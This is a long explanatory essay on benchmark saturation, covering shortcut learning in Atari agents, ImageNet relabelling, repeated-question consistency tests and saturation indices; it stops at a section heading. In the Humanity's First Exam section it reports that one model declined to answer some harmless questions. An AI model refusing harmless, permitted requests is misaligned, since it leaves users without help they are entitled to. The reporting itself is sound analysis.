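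The comparison favours the specialists in some ways. They had trained at length on their games, while the general models had not trained on them for the test. The developers also switched off sticky actions, which may help an agent that has learned exact timings. The gap may already be smaller, because the best-known models in the test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all had successors by the time the paper came out. One newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which the developers used to analyse failures, answered 93% of the test questions correctly, compared with 86% for the best model under test.

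### New versions of a familiar test

Researchers can also ask new questions with the same games by changing another part of the benchmark. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) changed the controls. A player could push the Atari joystick any distance in any direction, but the console registered only nine positions. In the continuous version, the agent chooses an angle, a distance and a number for the fire button, and the software converts the angle and distance into one of those positions.

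This allows a direct comparison between DQN's relatives and continuous-control methods, which researchers mostly test on simulated robots. Farebrother and Castro tried SAC, a popular continuous-control method. It reached only about 40% of the human level on the interquartile mean, far behind DQN, although it beat DQN in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede. The new controls are probably not the main cause of the low score, because a version of SAC that used the ordinary actions did even worse. They suspect the cause is SAC's settings, which nobody had tuned for these games.

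In *JAXtari* (October 2026), Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 of the games to run on a graphics processor, which can run thousands of copies at once. An agent can take 100 million steps in under an hour on one processor. At that speed, 100 runs on each of the 15 games in their main test would take at most 1,500 GPU hours. They used a simpler algorithm than Rainbow, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 1.4 million hours above. Still, it suggests that well-funded laboratories could afford the number of runs that Jordan and colleagues call for. Delfosse and colleagues used three runs per game.

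Researchers can also edit the rules of these games, for instance by moving the ladders in Kangaroo or turning a bonus into a penalty. Agents trained on the normal games generally scored lower on the edited ones. However, the games are copies. Agents learn them at a similar pace to the originals, but details such as timing and collisions may differ, and not every edit is a meaningful test. The more researchers change the benchmark, the less they can rely on years of earlier results.

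### The case against

Researchers who work on Atari use time and computing power that they could spend on something else, and video games can look irrelevant now that so many people use language models. Castro replies that language models grew out of decades of research that nobody had aimed at such products, and that concentrating on one kind of research means missing discoveries. This is a good argument for variety, but it would support work on a robot simulator or a newer game just as well.

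Castro can point out that reviewers already know the Atari games and that the games' designers had no stake in AI research, which is often not true of newer tests. Reviewers have a strong argument against an Atari paper whose main claim is a higher average score, because the evidence on settings and repeated runs suggests that many such claims are unreliable. Their argument is much weaker against a paper that uses the games to explain why a method works. A reviewer who rejects both kinds of paper discourages research that might make the scores easier to trust.

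After more than a decade of using these games, researchers may also have unintentionally fitted their methods to them. Farebrother and Castro cite a 2020 study by Taiga and colleagues of elaborate exploration methods that had done well on Montezuma's Revenge and other famously hard games. When Taiga and colleagues included easier games as well, those methods did worse than occasionally taking a random action. Testing on a broader range of the old games exposed this problem, but only new games can reveal whether methods have been fitted to the collection as a whole.

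The most serious doubt is whether lessons from Atari hold anywhere else. If the best batch size for Kangaroo is wrong for Gopher, there is little reason to expect it to suit a robot. Castro takes the same evidence as a reason to keep working on Atari until methods are less sensitive to their settings. Explanations are more likely to transfer than settings. The argument about learned models and recorded experience, for example, does not depend on any particular game.

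The balloon controller is some evidence that work on Atari is useful elsewhere, because the Atari researchers Bellemare, Machado and Castro were among its developers. But Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that large teams needed many months to adapt earlier methods to projects like this one, so it is hard to tell how much the controller depended on findings from Atari and how much on the specialists' adaptations.

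## Does a top score show that the task has been mastered?

A system can earn a top score without having mastered the task, so the score alone can't settle whether a saturated benchmark needs new tasks. People who want to replace the benchmark usually assume that the best systems have mastered its tasks, in which case only new tasks can show further progress. People who would rather keep the old tasks, under better rules or with a higher standard, suspect that a system with a top score may still have weaknesses those tasks could expose.

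A system may have found a shortcut, meaning that it relies on some feature of the test that happens to go along with success but has little to do with the skill. The Brute, which memorised sequences of moves, is an extreme case. Errors in the benchmark can also create a false ceiling, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did, and the task then looks exhausted. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the test:

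| Explanation of the high score | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Change details that make the task no harder for a person | The score holds |
| Shortcut | Make the same change, and train a fresh system on the changed version | The old system's score falls, but the fresh system does well |
| Ceiling made of errors | Correct the answer key and mark the same answers again | Scores change, and the order of the top systems may change too |

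Without the fresh system as a control, nobody can tell whether the old system had used a shortcut or the changed version was harder.

### Atari's own game modes

The console's own game variants, which the 2018 version of ALE opened up, let researchers run this test without designing anything. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games. They then had it play nine other versions without further training, and trained fresh copies of DQN on each of those versions for comparison. Five of the nine results were:

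| Game and change | Score on the default version | Same agent on the changed version | Fresh agent trained on the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Space Invaders, the shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, the aliens are hidden until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |
| Breakout, the bricks are hidden until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
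| Hero, the game starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |

The moving shields in Space Invaders are the clearest case. An agent trained from scratch with moving shields scored slightly more than DQN did in the default version, so the shields did not make the game harder to learn. But an agent trained on the default version lost almost two thirds of its score when the shields moved. The result for Hero is much less clear, because the later levels are harder and the scores of agents trained from scratch varied widely from run to run.

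These agents had trained with sticky actions, so they could not have been replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The 2018 protocol prevented that shortcut but not others.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the game's other three versions every 500,000 frames during training. On two of them, its score rose at first and then fell, while its score on the default version kept improving. The agent was overfitting, which means it adapted so closely to the default version that further training made it worse at closely related games.

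An agent that scores poorly on its first attempt at a variant may still have learned something it can reuse. When DQN continued training in the version of Space Invaders with moving shields, it reached 926 points after another 50 million frames, compared with 754 for an agent trained from scratch in that version for the same number of frames. It reached 1,034 if the first round of training had included two standard remedies for overfitting: a penalty on large network weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

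The study covered one algorithm and four games, and most of the variants were at least as hard as the default. Critics could reasonably reply that an agent may master a game and still struggle with a harder one.

### HackAtari and easier versions of the games

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt responded to this objection by making the games easier. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) created variants by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game was running, which let them freeze an enemy, recolour a car or remove a hazard without access to the game's code. The collection began with 50 variants of 16 games and grew within a year to more than 224 variants of 33 games.

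Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used 32 of these variants, spread over 17 games, to test six kinds of agent, including DQN. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. Two of the others were PPO, a widely used method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and IMPALA, which has a more elaborate network. The scores below are interquartile means:

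| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing | The player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

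Agents miss the ball in Pong when the computer opponent stops moving, although the ball is as visible as before, because they have learned to use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. The opponent normally moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Earlier researchers had looked at which parts of the screen influenced an agent's choices. They found that the ball and both paddles did, which looks like sensible play, so the shortcut was discovered only when the game was changed.

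Such failures were common but not universal. IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other agents lost more. But IMPALA's average on the variants was above the professional tester's score on the original games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, IMPALA scored 35 instead of 33 when all the cars were stopped, while PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8. Some agents also scored higher when a game became easier. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

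### The comparison with people

To show that the variants were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing it for a score and 15 minutes playing a variant of it. Scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant had a different maze. The Bank Heist variant is a doubtful simplification, since it adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and all five agents that tried it scored zero.

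The comparison is useful for showing which way scores changed, but it exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The human players all played the variant last, with less than half an hour of experience, so some of their improvement must have come from practice. They could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, which the agents could not. Finally, a beginner with a low score has plenty of room to improve, but an agent that already wins nearly every point in Pong cannot double its score.

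In the smaller study from 2024, PPO's score fell from 16.0 in the original Pong to −12.6 in the variant with the motionless opponent. The human players lost badly in both, averaging −13.7 in the original and −12.2 in the variant. The agent's shortcut had made it look far better than these players, and without it the agent was about as good as they were. The drop therefore doesn't show that people are good at Pong and agents are not.

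As a control, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the variants. In Pong it scored 18.1, which shows that the changed game was fully learnable and supports the shortcut explanation. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey and also earns points for punching monkeys. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, people's scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200, but PPO scored zero even after training on that version. Agents tend to learn the punching, and without monkeys PPO never found another reward. This is as much a failure to explore as a shortcut, and it would be hard to separate the two without an agent that can learn the changed game.

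Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, cope better with changes to the games. Changes of colour barely affected them, and one such type, which uses simple decision trees, kept its losses under 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most of these agents still did much worse when the rules of play changed. So the ordinary agents fail partly, but not only, because they don't see the objects clearly.

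*JAXtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, found similar drops on edited games. It recommends reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately, because changing the rewards can change the aim of the game, and an agent that keeps pursuing the old aim has not necessarily used a shortcut.

For many standard agents, a top score in Pong or Boxing is not evidence of mastery in the ordinary sense. The results are weaker evidence about the strongest agents, because Blüml and colleagues did not test Agent57, MuZero or the record-breaking LBC, and IMPALA's results suggest that a different design can reduce the problem considerably.

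### Atari with a camera and a real joystick

One way to test whether a skill carries over is to make small changes to the game. Another is to change the conditions under which the agent plays. In ALE, the game waits until the agent has chosen its next action, however long that takes, whereas a game on a console keeps running while the player decides.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games under the same conditions as a person. A camera films a small screen showing the game. A computer processes the pictures and chooses an action, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. Printed-style markers beside the game picture indicate the reward, so the agent receives all its input through the camera. The set-up costs less than $1,000.

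The robot takes about 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames, to respond to what appears on the screen, not counting the time the neural network takes to choose an action. This is similar to a person's reaction time. Sticky actions, by comparison, delay a change of action by 6 milliseconds on average. With the robot's delay, the picture an agent sees is already out of date, so it has to act on where the ball will be.

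Javed and colleagues trained an agent on six games, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time, and repeated each experiment four or five times. The agent still improved in every game, without human intervention in about 145 hours of play. It did not reach top scores, however. In Pong, it lost more points than it won over the whole training period.

The team then moved the trained agents to a second robot built to the same design, with its own joystick. The agents played worse on it in all six games, with the largest drops where timing mattered most. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The team let the Pong and Kangaroo agents keep learning on the second robot, and their performance improved again.

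This looks more like a skill fitted too closely to one machine than like the shortcut in Pong. The agent was following the ball, but it had learned exactly how long one joystick took to respond. A person who picks up a different controller also needs a little time to adjust. Still, the result shows that a score measured on the training machine overstates how well an agent will do on another, even a nominally identical one.

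The robot study does not show how the famous Atari agents would perform, because Javed and colleagues did not test any agent with a top ALE score on the robot. They suggest this as future work, and the results would inform the dispute over saturation. If agents trained for hundreds of millions of frames in ALE failed on the robot, the old games would still pose a hard and practical problem, and researchers would not need new games to study it.

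### ImageNet's second test set and corrected labels

Atari games have no answer key, so the clearest studies of how errors in an answer key limit scores come from image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main benchmark for computer vision for most of the 2010s. Researchers trained systems on more than a million of the photographs and always tested them on the same 50,000 others. The studies described here are several years old and concern much weaker systems than today's, but researchers have re-tested few famous benchmarks so thoroughly.

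Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether a decade of work on one test set had produced systems that fitted only that set. They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. But the systems' ranking stayed much the same, and a one-point gain on the old set went with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

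The newest systems did not lose the most accuracy on the new photographs. They should have if researchers had been tuning systems to the quirks of the old photographs, because the newest would have benefited most from the tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore blamed the drop on the new photographs being slightly harder. They had chosen these photographs partly by how often crowd workers agreed that a photograph matched its label, and when they kept only the ones with the highest agreement, the drop disappeared.

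*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise in those measures of agreement had made the new set harder than its makers intended. After correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so most of what had looked like a failure to generalise came from how the new test was built. The same could happen with an Atari variant whose designers misjudge its difficulty, which is a strong reason to insist on a control.

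Each photograph in the benchmark had exactly one correct label, even if it showed a desk with a computer, a keyboard and a coffee mug. Some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", overlapped almost completely. A system could therefore lose a point for a sensible answer, or gain one by learning which of two near-synonyms the labellers tended to use.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the benchmark's test photographs. They gathered plausible labels from a range of models, asked people to judge each one, and accepted every label that fitted. When they rescored existing systems, recent ones had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones, so some of the apparent progress had come from learning quirks of the original labelling.

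The original labels matched the new ones on only about 90% of the photographs, and the best systems of the time matched the new ones slightly more often. The systems had therefore become better than the original labels at naming what people saw in the pictures. Past that point, a higher score on the original labels no longer had to mean better recognition, and a system could lose points for a correct answer.

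Label errors would therefore have kept even a perfect model's score below 100%. Correcting the labels kept ImageNet useful without new photographs, and Beyer and colleagues thought researchers could keep using it with better labels.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues followed this up in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022) by examining every remaining mistake of some of the best systems. Nearly half were not mistakes, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. So even after a decade of progress, the best systems had not fully mastered the task, and their raw score was a poor guide to how much they could still improve.

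### Easy questions asked again and again

A system that has mastered a task should succeed at it every time, or nearly so. Most benchmarks for language models ask each question once and report the average, so they don't measure this consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, introduces a test for it with 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

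The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, clause order or picture details, but they test the same skill at the same level of difficulty. The team asked each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic every question six times. Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

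For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is:

(number of ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers)

There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and if one answer is wrong, only five of those choices leave it out. A single mistake therefore reduces the question's score to a third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so it also falls to a third if the other three are perfect. The same family's average score on a single try would be 23 out of 24, or 96%.

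| Model | Correct on one try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, so by that measure the exam was almost saturated when it came out. They averaged 86% on the strict measure, which left room to improve and showed larger differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try and by 29 on the strict measure. A few points of that gap arose because Opus 5.5 declined to answer some harmless questions, which the team counted as failures.

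Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that the top models solved almost every family at least once. That is a lenient test, because a model passes with one correct answer in 16 attempts, four at each of a family's four questions. The table suggests a different explanation for the failures of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so nearly all its failures were on about a dozen easy questions that it missed every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, was erratic. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

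The wrong answers also help show whether models lack a skill or take shortcuts. About 73% involved misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. These results point to a gap in perception. Shortcuts were less common. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose crucial detail had changed, or accepted a false premise.

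Errors in the exam probably explain little of the shortfall. Of 251 families whose original question people could solve, the team discarded 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the remaining failures, it judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct. It was one of the models tested, but it reviewed its competitors' answers as well as its own.

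The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, since it includes only questions that at least one model on a panel of earlier models had answered wrong. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The human volunteers, working without calculators or other aids, answered 90.8% of the final set's original questions correctly on one try, fewer than the best models did. They were not asked to answer every variant four times. If their slips were independent and equally likely on every question, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real slips are probably less evenly spread, so the true figure would be higher, but there is no direct comparison with the models.

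Scoring models on consistency can reveal room for improvement on a test that seemed finished, without adding questions, much as comparing scores with human world records did for Atari. That room may not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strict measure, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Kelly and colleagues expect that developers will have to keep updating such tests as the standard for what counts as basic rises.

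## What makes a successor benchmark informative?

Stricter scoring can reveal room for improvement for a while, but some benchmarks do need replacing, and the replacement can be just as uninformative. Bowman and Dahl argue that a good language benchmark should give high scores only to systems that can do the task, be marked reliably, be hard or large enough to detect differences that matter, and not favour systems with harmful social biases. Castro wants diverse benchmarks that researchers understand well and can extend, and that were not designed for AI research. Akhtar and colleagues recommend more questions, regular updates, published uncertainty estimates and a plan for retirement. Builders also have to consider cost and whether the new scores are comparable with the old ones.

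### Validity, headroom and correct marking

A benchmark is valid if its scores measure the skill it is meant to test. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to prove this, but they suggest checking that a clear improvement on the benchmark brings a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task. ImageNet passed a version of this check, since models that scored higher on the old photographs also scored higher on the new ones. The Atari agents trained on Pong failed it because their performance collapsed when the opponent stood still.

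It is much easier to make a benchmark hard than to make it valid. As Bowman and Dahl point out, anyone could build a test entirely from a model's own mistakes. The model would score zero, but we would learn little about how well it does the task. Keeping only questions that a reference model fails is a milder form of the same fault, because it removes questions that test skills the model already has, even if the task requires those skills. Suppose the reference model handles dates well and negation badly, so that most of the remaining questions involve negation. A new model that is good at negation and very bad with dates would top the leaderboard, even if it made just as many mistakes on the full task.

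Benchmark labels can be unreliable because of carelessness, unclear instructions or genuine disagreement. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. A system that learns to predict the majority answer to such questions can outscore any individual person, who is only giving an honest opinion, and so appear superhuman.

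Humanity's Last Exam shows how serious marking problems can be on a hard test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created its 2,500 questions and described them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked every question in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged the wording and the answer, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after corrections, and 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed.

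Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version of the exam. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If their scores on the other questions barely changed, about a quarter of the questions had such errors. Part of the gain may come from how the errors were found. The models' attempts helped to flag suspicious questions, so an error that matched their answers was less likely to be noticed. Even so, some of the apparent room for improvement on the original exam was due to its errors.

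### Enough questions to detect a difference

Bowman and Dahl compare two improvements, from 80% to 81% and from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes one error in twenty. A few thousand questions are usually enough to detect the first, but they estimate that detecting the second takes a hundred times as many.

That estimate is probably too high. The second improvement is ten times smaller, which would require 100 times as many questions if the variance of a single answer stayed the same. But that variance, p(1 − p), falls from 0.16 at 80% accuracy to 0.0196 at 98%, so the number of questions rises only about twelvefold.

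The difference matters because good questions are expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that having ten people label each of 500,000 examples, at 45 seconds per label and $15 an hour, would cost over $1 million. At the same rates, 50,000 examples would cost about $100,000, which many more research groups could afford.

Researchers rarely check whether a difference in scores is larger than the noise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

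### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to show how well a benchmark still separates the best systems. It compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the gap that noise could produce:

m = n^α

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the damped number used in the formula, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to luck. The damping exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5. The index is close to 1 when the gaps between the top scores are small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when they are large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, from 0.01 to 0.3 low, from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

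Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a top score of 92% and a fifth score of 90%. With α at 0.5, the formula counts only 100 questions. The standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.09) ÷ 100), or about 0.040. The gap of 0.02 is about half of that, so R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which is high. With a different exponent, the same scores give very different results:

| Exponent α | Questions counted | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
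|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.9 | Almost 0 | Very low |

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary statistical formula for independent questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size.

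The choice of exponent also changes how real benchmarks are rated. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The published index is 0.92, which is rated very high, but an exponent of 1 would give about 0.14, which is rated low.

Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stay in the same category when the exponent changes from 0.5 to 1. The other 49 move to a less saturated category, because a larger exponent always lowers the index. With an exponent of 0, 46 benchmarks move to a more saturated category. Akhtar and colleagues reply that most moves are to a neighbouring category and that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the exponents 0.5 and 1. The index is therefore reasonably good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence that a particular benchmark is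 highly saturated or of how many are.

Neither exponent is clearly right. The ordinary formula accounts only for variation in which questions are on the test. Scores also vary with the prompt and the surrounding software, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. But counting only the square root of the number of questions is a crude way to allow for it. Running the same models several times with different prompts and software would measure it directly.

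The categories also fit poorly with the study's own definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top systems as statistically alike when R is 1.96 or less, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. They describe Humanity's Last Exam as having strong discriminative power, but it had an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. By their test, its first and fifth models were statistically alike despite being 11.4 points apart. The damping causes this, because the gap would be almost nine times the standard error if all 2,500 questions were counted.

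One alternative is to report several numbers instead of one. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores discrimination, distance from saturation and influence separately before combining them. It gave an average of 0.225 to benchmarks that researchers widely regard as worn out and 0.605 to benchmarks that still appear in reports on new models. These averages match common opinion but don't show that the opinion is right. The separate scores are more useful than the total. For example, the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP still separate systems to some extent but score poorly on distance from saturation.

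### What 60 language benchmarks show about design

Akhtar and colleagues used their index to find out which kinds of benchmark last. They drew candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each. With the exponent at 0.5, saturation was high for 15 of the 60 benchmarks and very high for another 14.

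They then tested several common beliefs about what protects a benchmark:

| Supposed protection | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 private, 56 public | No reliable difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No reliable difference |
| Questions not built from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No reliable difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturation, but the multilingual ones were 16 months younger on average |
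| Expert authors | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Less saturation at similar ages, but the groups differed in age |

Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The result for expert-made benchmarks is the most encouraging, since some of them, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, remained unsaturated after years of use. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effects of authorship and age.

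When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. They suspect that developers gradually adapt their systems to a fixed test, though they can't confirm this from the data.

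The effect of test size is partly built into the index. More questions reduce the standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Large tests measure small differences more precisely, but the study can't show how much more useful they are in practice. The combined analysis explained 88% of the variation in the index, but it used many predictors and only 60 benchmarks, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds.

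Regular updates did not guarantee separation between the top models either. LiveBench, which adds recent material to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. Its top five models were within 1.09 points of each other on 1,000 questions. Even with an exponent of 1, the index would be about 0.7. This is stagnation, which new questions of the same kind may not end.

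A simple model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests why secrecy might do less than people expect. The model gives each question a discriminating power:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models. Exposure runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.9 even a question of ideal difficulty keeps only a tenth of its power. Exposure includes both leaked answers and developers' tuning of their systems to the test's format or scoring rule. Hiding the answers prevents only the leaks. The formula is an assumption about how exposure works, but it is consistent with the study's result for private tests.

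### Independent authors, familiarity and variety

Castro worries that researchers who write their own tests may design rewards badly or in ways that suit their methods. Bowman and Dahl similarly worry that expert authors will concentrate on features of language that researchers already study. Atari games avoid both problems because commercial designers made them for players. For Humanity's Last Exam, according to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Using so many contributors reduces the influence of any one author, but unlike the Atari designers, all of them were writing for an AI test.

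Independence makes Atari scores less valid as a measure of progress in AI, because nobody designed them for that purpose. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can sometimes raise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a person would consider the aim of the game.

Castro's demand that researchers understand a benchmark well is harder to defend as a criterion for a successor, since no new benchmark is well understood at first. It is an argument for extending an old benchmark instead. Long use doesn't guarantee understanding either, since researchers used the Atari games for years under incompatible rules. Toromanoff and colleagues mention that the reduced set of joystick actions in some games differed between versions of the Atari software, which made a Breakout result hard to reproduce.

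Castro lists many extensions of ALE, including versions that hide part of the screen, support several players or describe the objects in a game. Reviewers don't have to learn a new set of tasks for these, but earlier scores are less useful for comparison.

Variety helps only if researchers use all of it, as the changing order of DQN and Rainbow on different sets of games showed.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

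Companies have little reason to abandon a benchmark on which their models look good, and changing one breaks the sequence of scores on a leaderboard. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, therefore want builders to publish a retirement plan when they launch a test. They list seven grounds for retirement:

- saturation
- contamination
- a statistical bias that systems can exploit
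- many marking errors
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in the meaning of the task or its labels

A benchmark can be retired in part. One study found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it checked, a much higher rate than in the test as a whole, so dropping or correcting that subject would be a sensible first step. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a version number beside every score and a named person to answer queries. If a benchmark's builders refuse to act or can no longer be reached, they propose that outside bodies such as the European Union's AI Office publish lists of retired benchmarks.

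They set no thresholds because they preferred flexible guidance, so people can still have the arguments a plan is supposed to prevent. A rule to retire a benchmark when its saturation index reaches 0.7 would retire the example with 10,000 questions if the index uses an exponent of 0.5, but keep it if the exponent is 1. A useful rule has to fix the formula, the exponent and the set of systems as well as the threshold.

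Rules also need enforcement. SuperGLUE required researchers to test for gender bias before they could see their other results, a practical way to meet Bowman and Dahl's fourth demand. Most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores still left out the bias result. Bowman and Dahl suggest showing researchers only a combined score that includes bias, so that they cannot leave it out.

### Where the criteria conflict

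A private test is harder to memorise but also harder to check. Zhai and colleagues could correct Humanity's Last Exam because they had its questions and answers. If the test had been private, outsiders would have had to trust its owners. One compromise is to publish most of the questions and keep a comparable set private. A large gap between the scores on the two sets would then suggest memorisation. In Atari, sticky actions defend against memorised sequences without secrecy, because the delays are unpredictable even when the rules are public.

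Replacing a benchmark's questions limits memorisation but makes old and new scores hard to compare. After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, its makers used AI models with web search to find questions that someone could look up. According to Scale AI, they removed those that were easy to find and replaced some from a backup pool, so scores from before and after the change come from slightly different tests.

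Retesting the old systems solves the problem if it takes little enough effort. San Joaquin and colleagues note that leading language models need no special training for a benchmark, so testing them on a new version is quick. Atari agents have to train again on every game, and Machado and colleagues give the effort this takes as one reason researchers compared scores from different protocols. Frequent rule changes are therefore much more harmful in Atari than in language benchmarks.

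The harder a question is, the fewer people can check its answer. The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam include some that need specialist knowledge Zhai and colleagues did not have available. Bowman and Dahl accept that either harder questions or more questions can make a test more precise. Adding more questions is safer for testing an ability that ordinary people have, because many people can check the answers. For expert knowledge, builders have to pay for checking, and they should do it before launch because errors will affect every score reported until they are fixed.

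### Four benchmarks against the criteria

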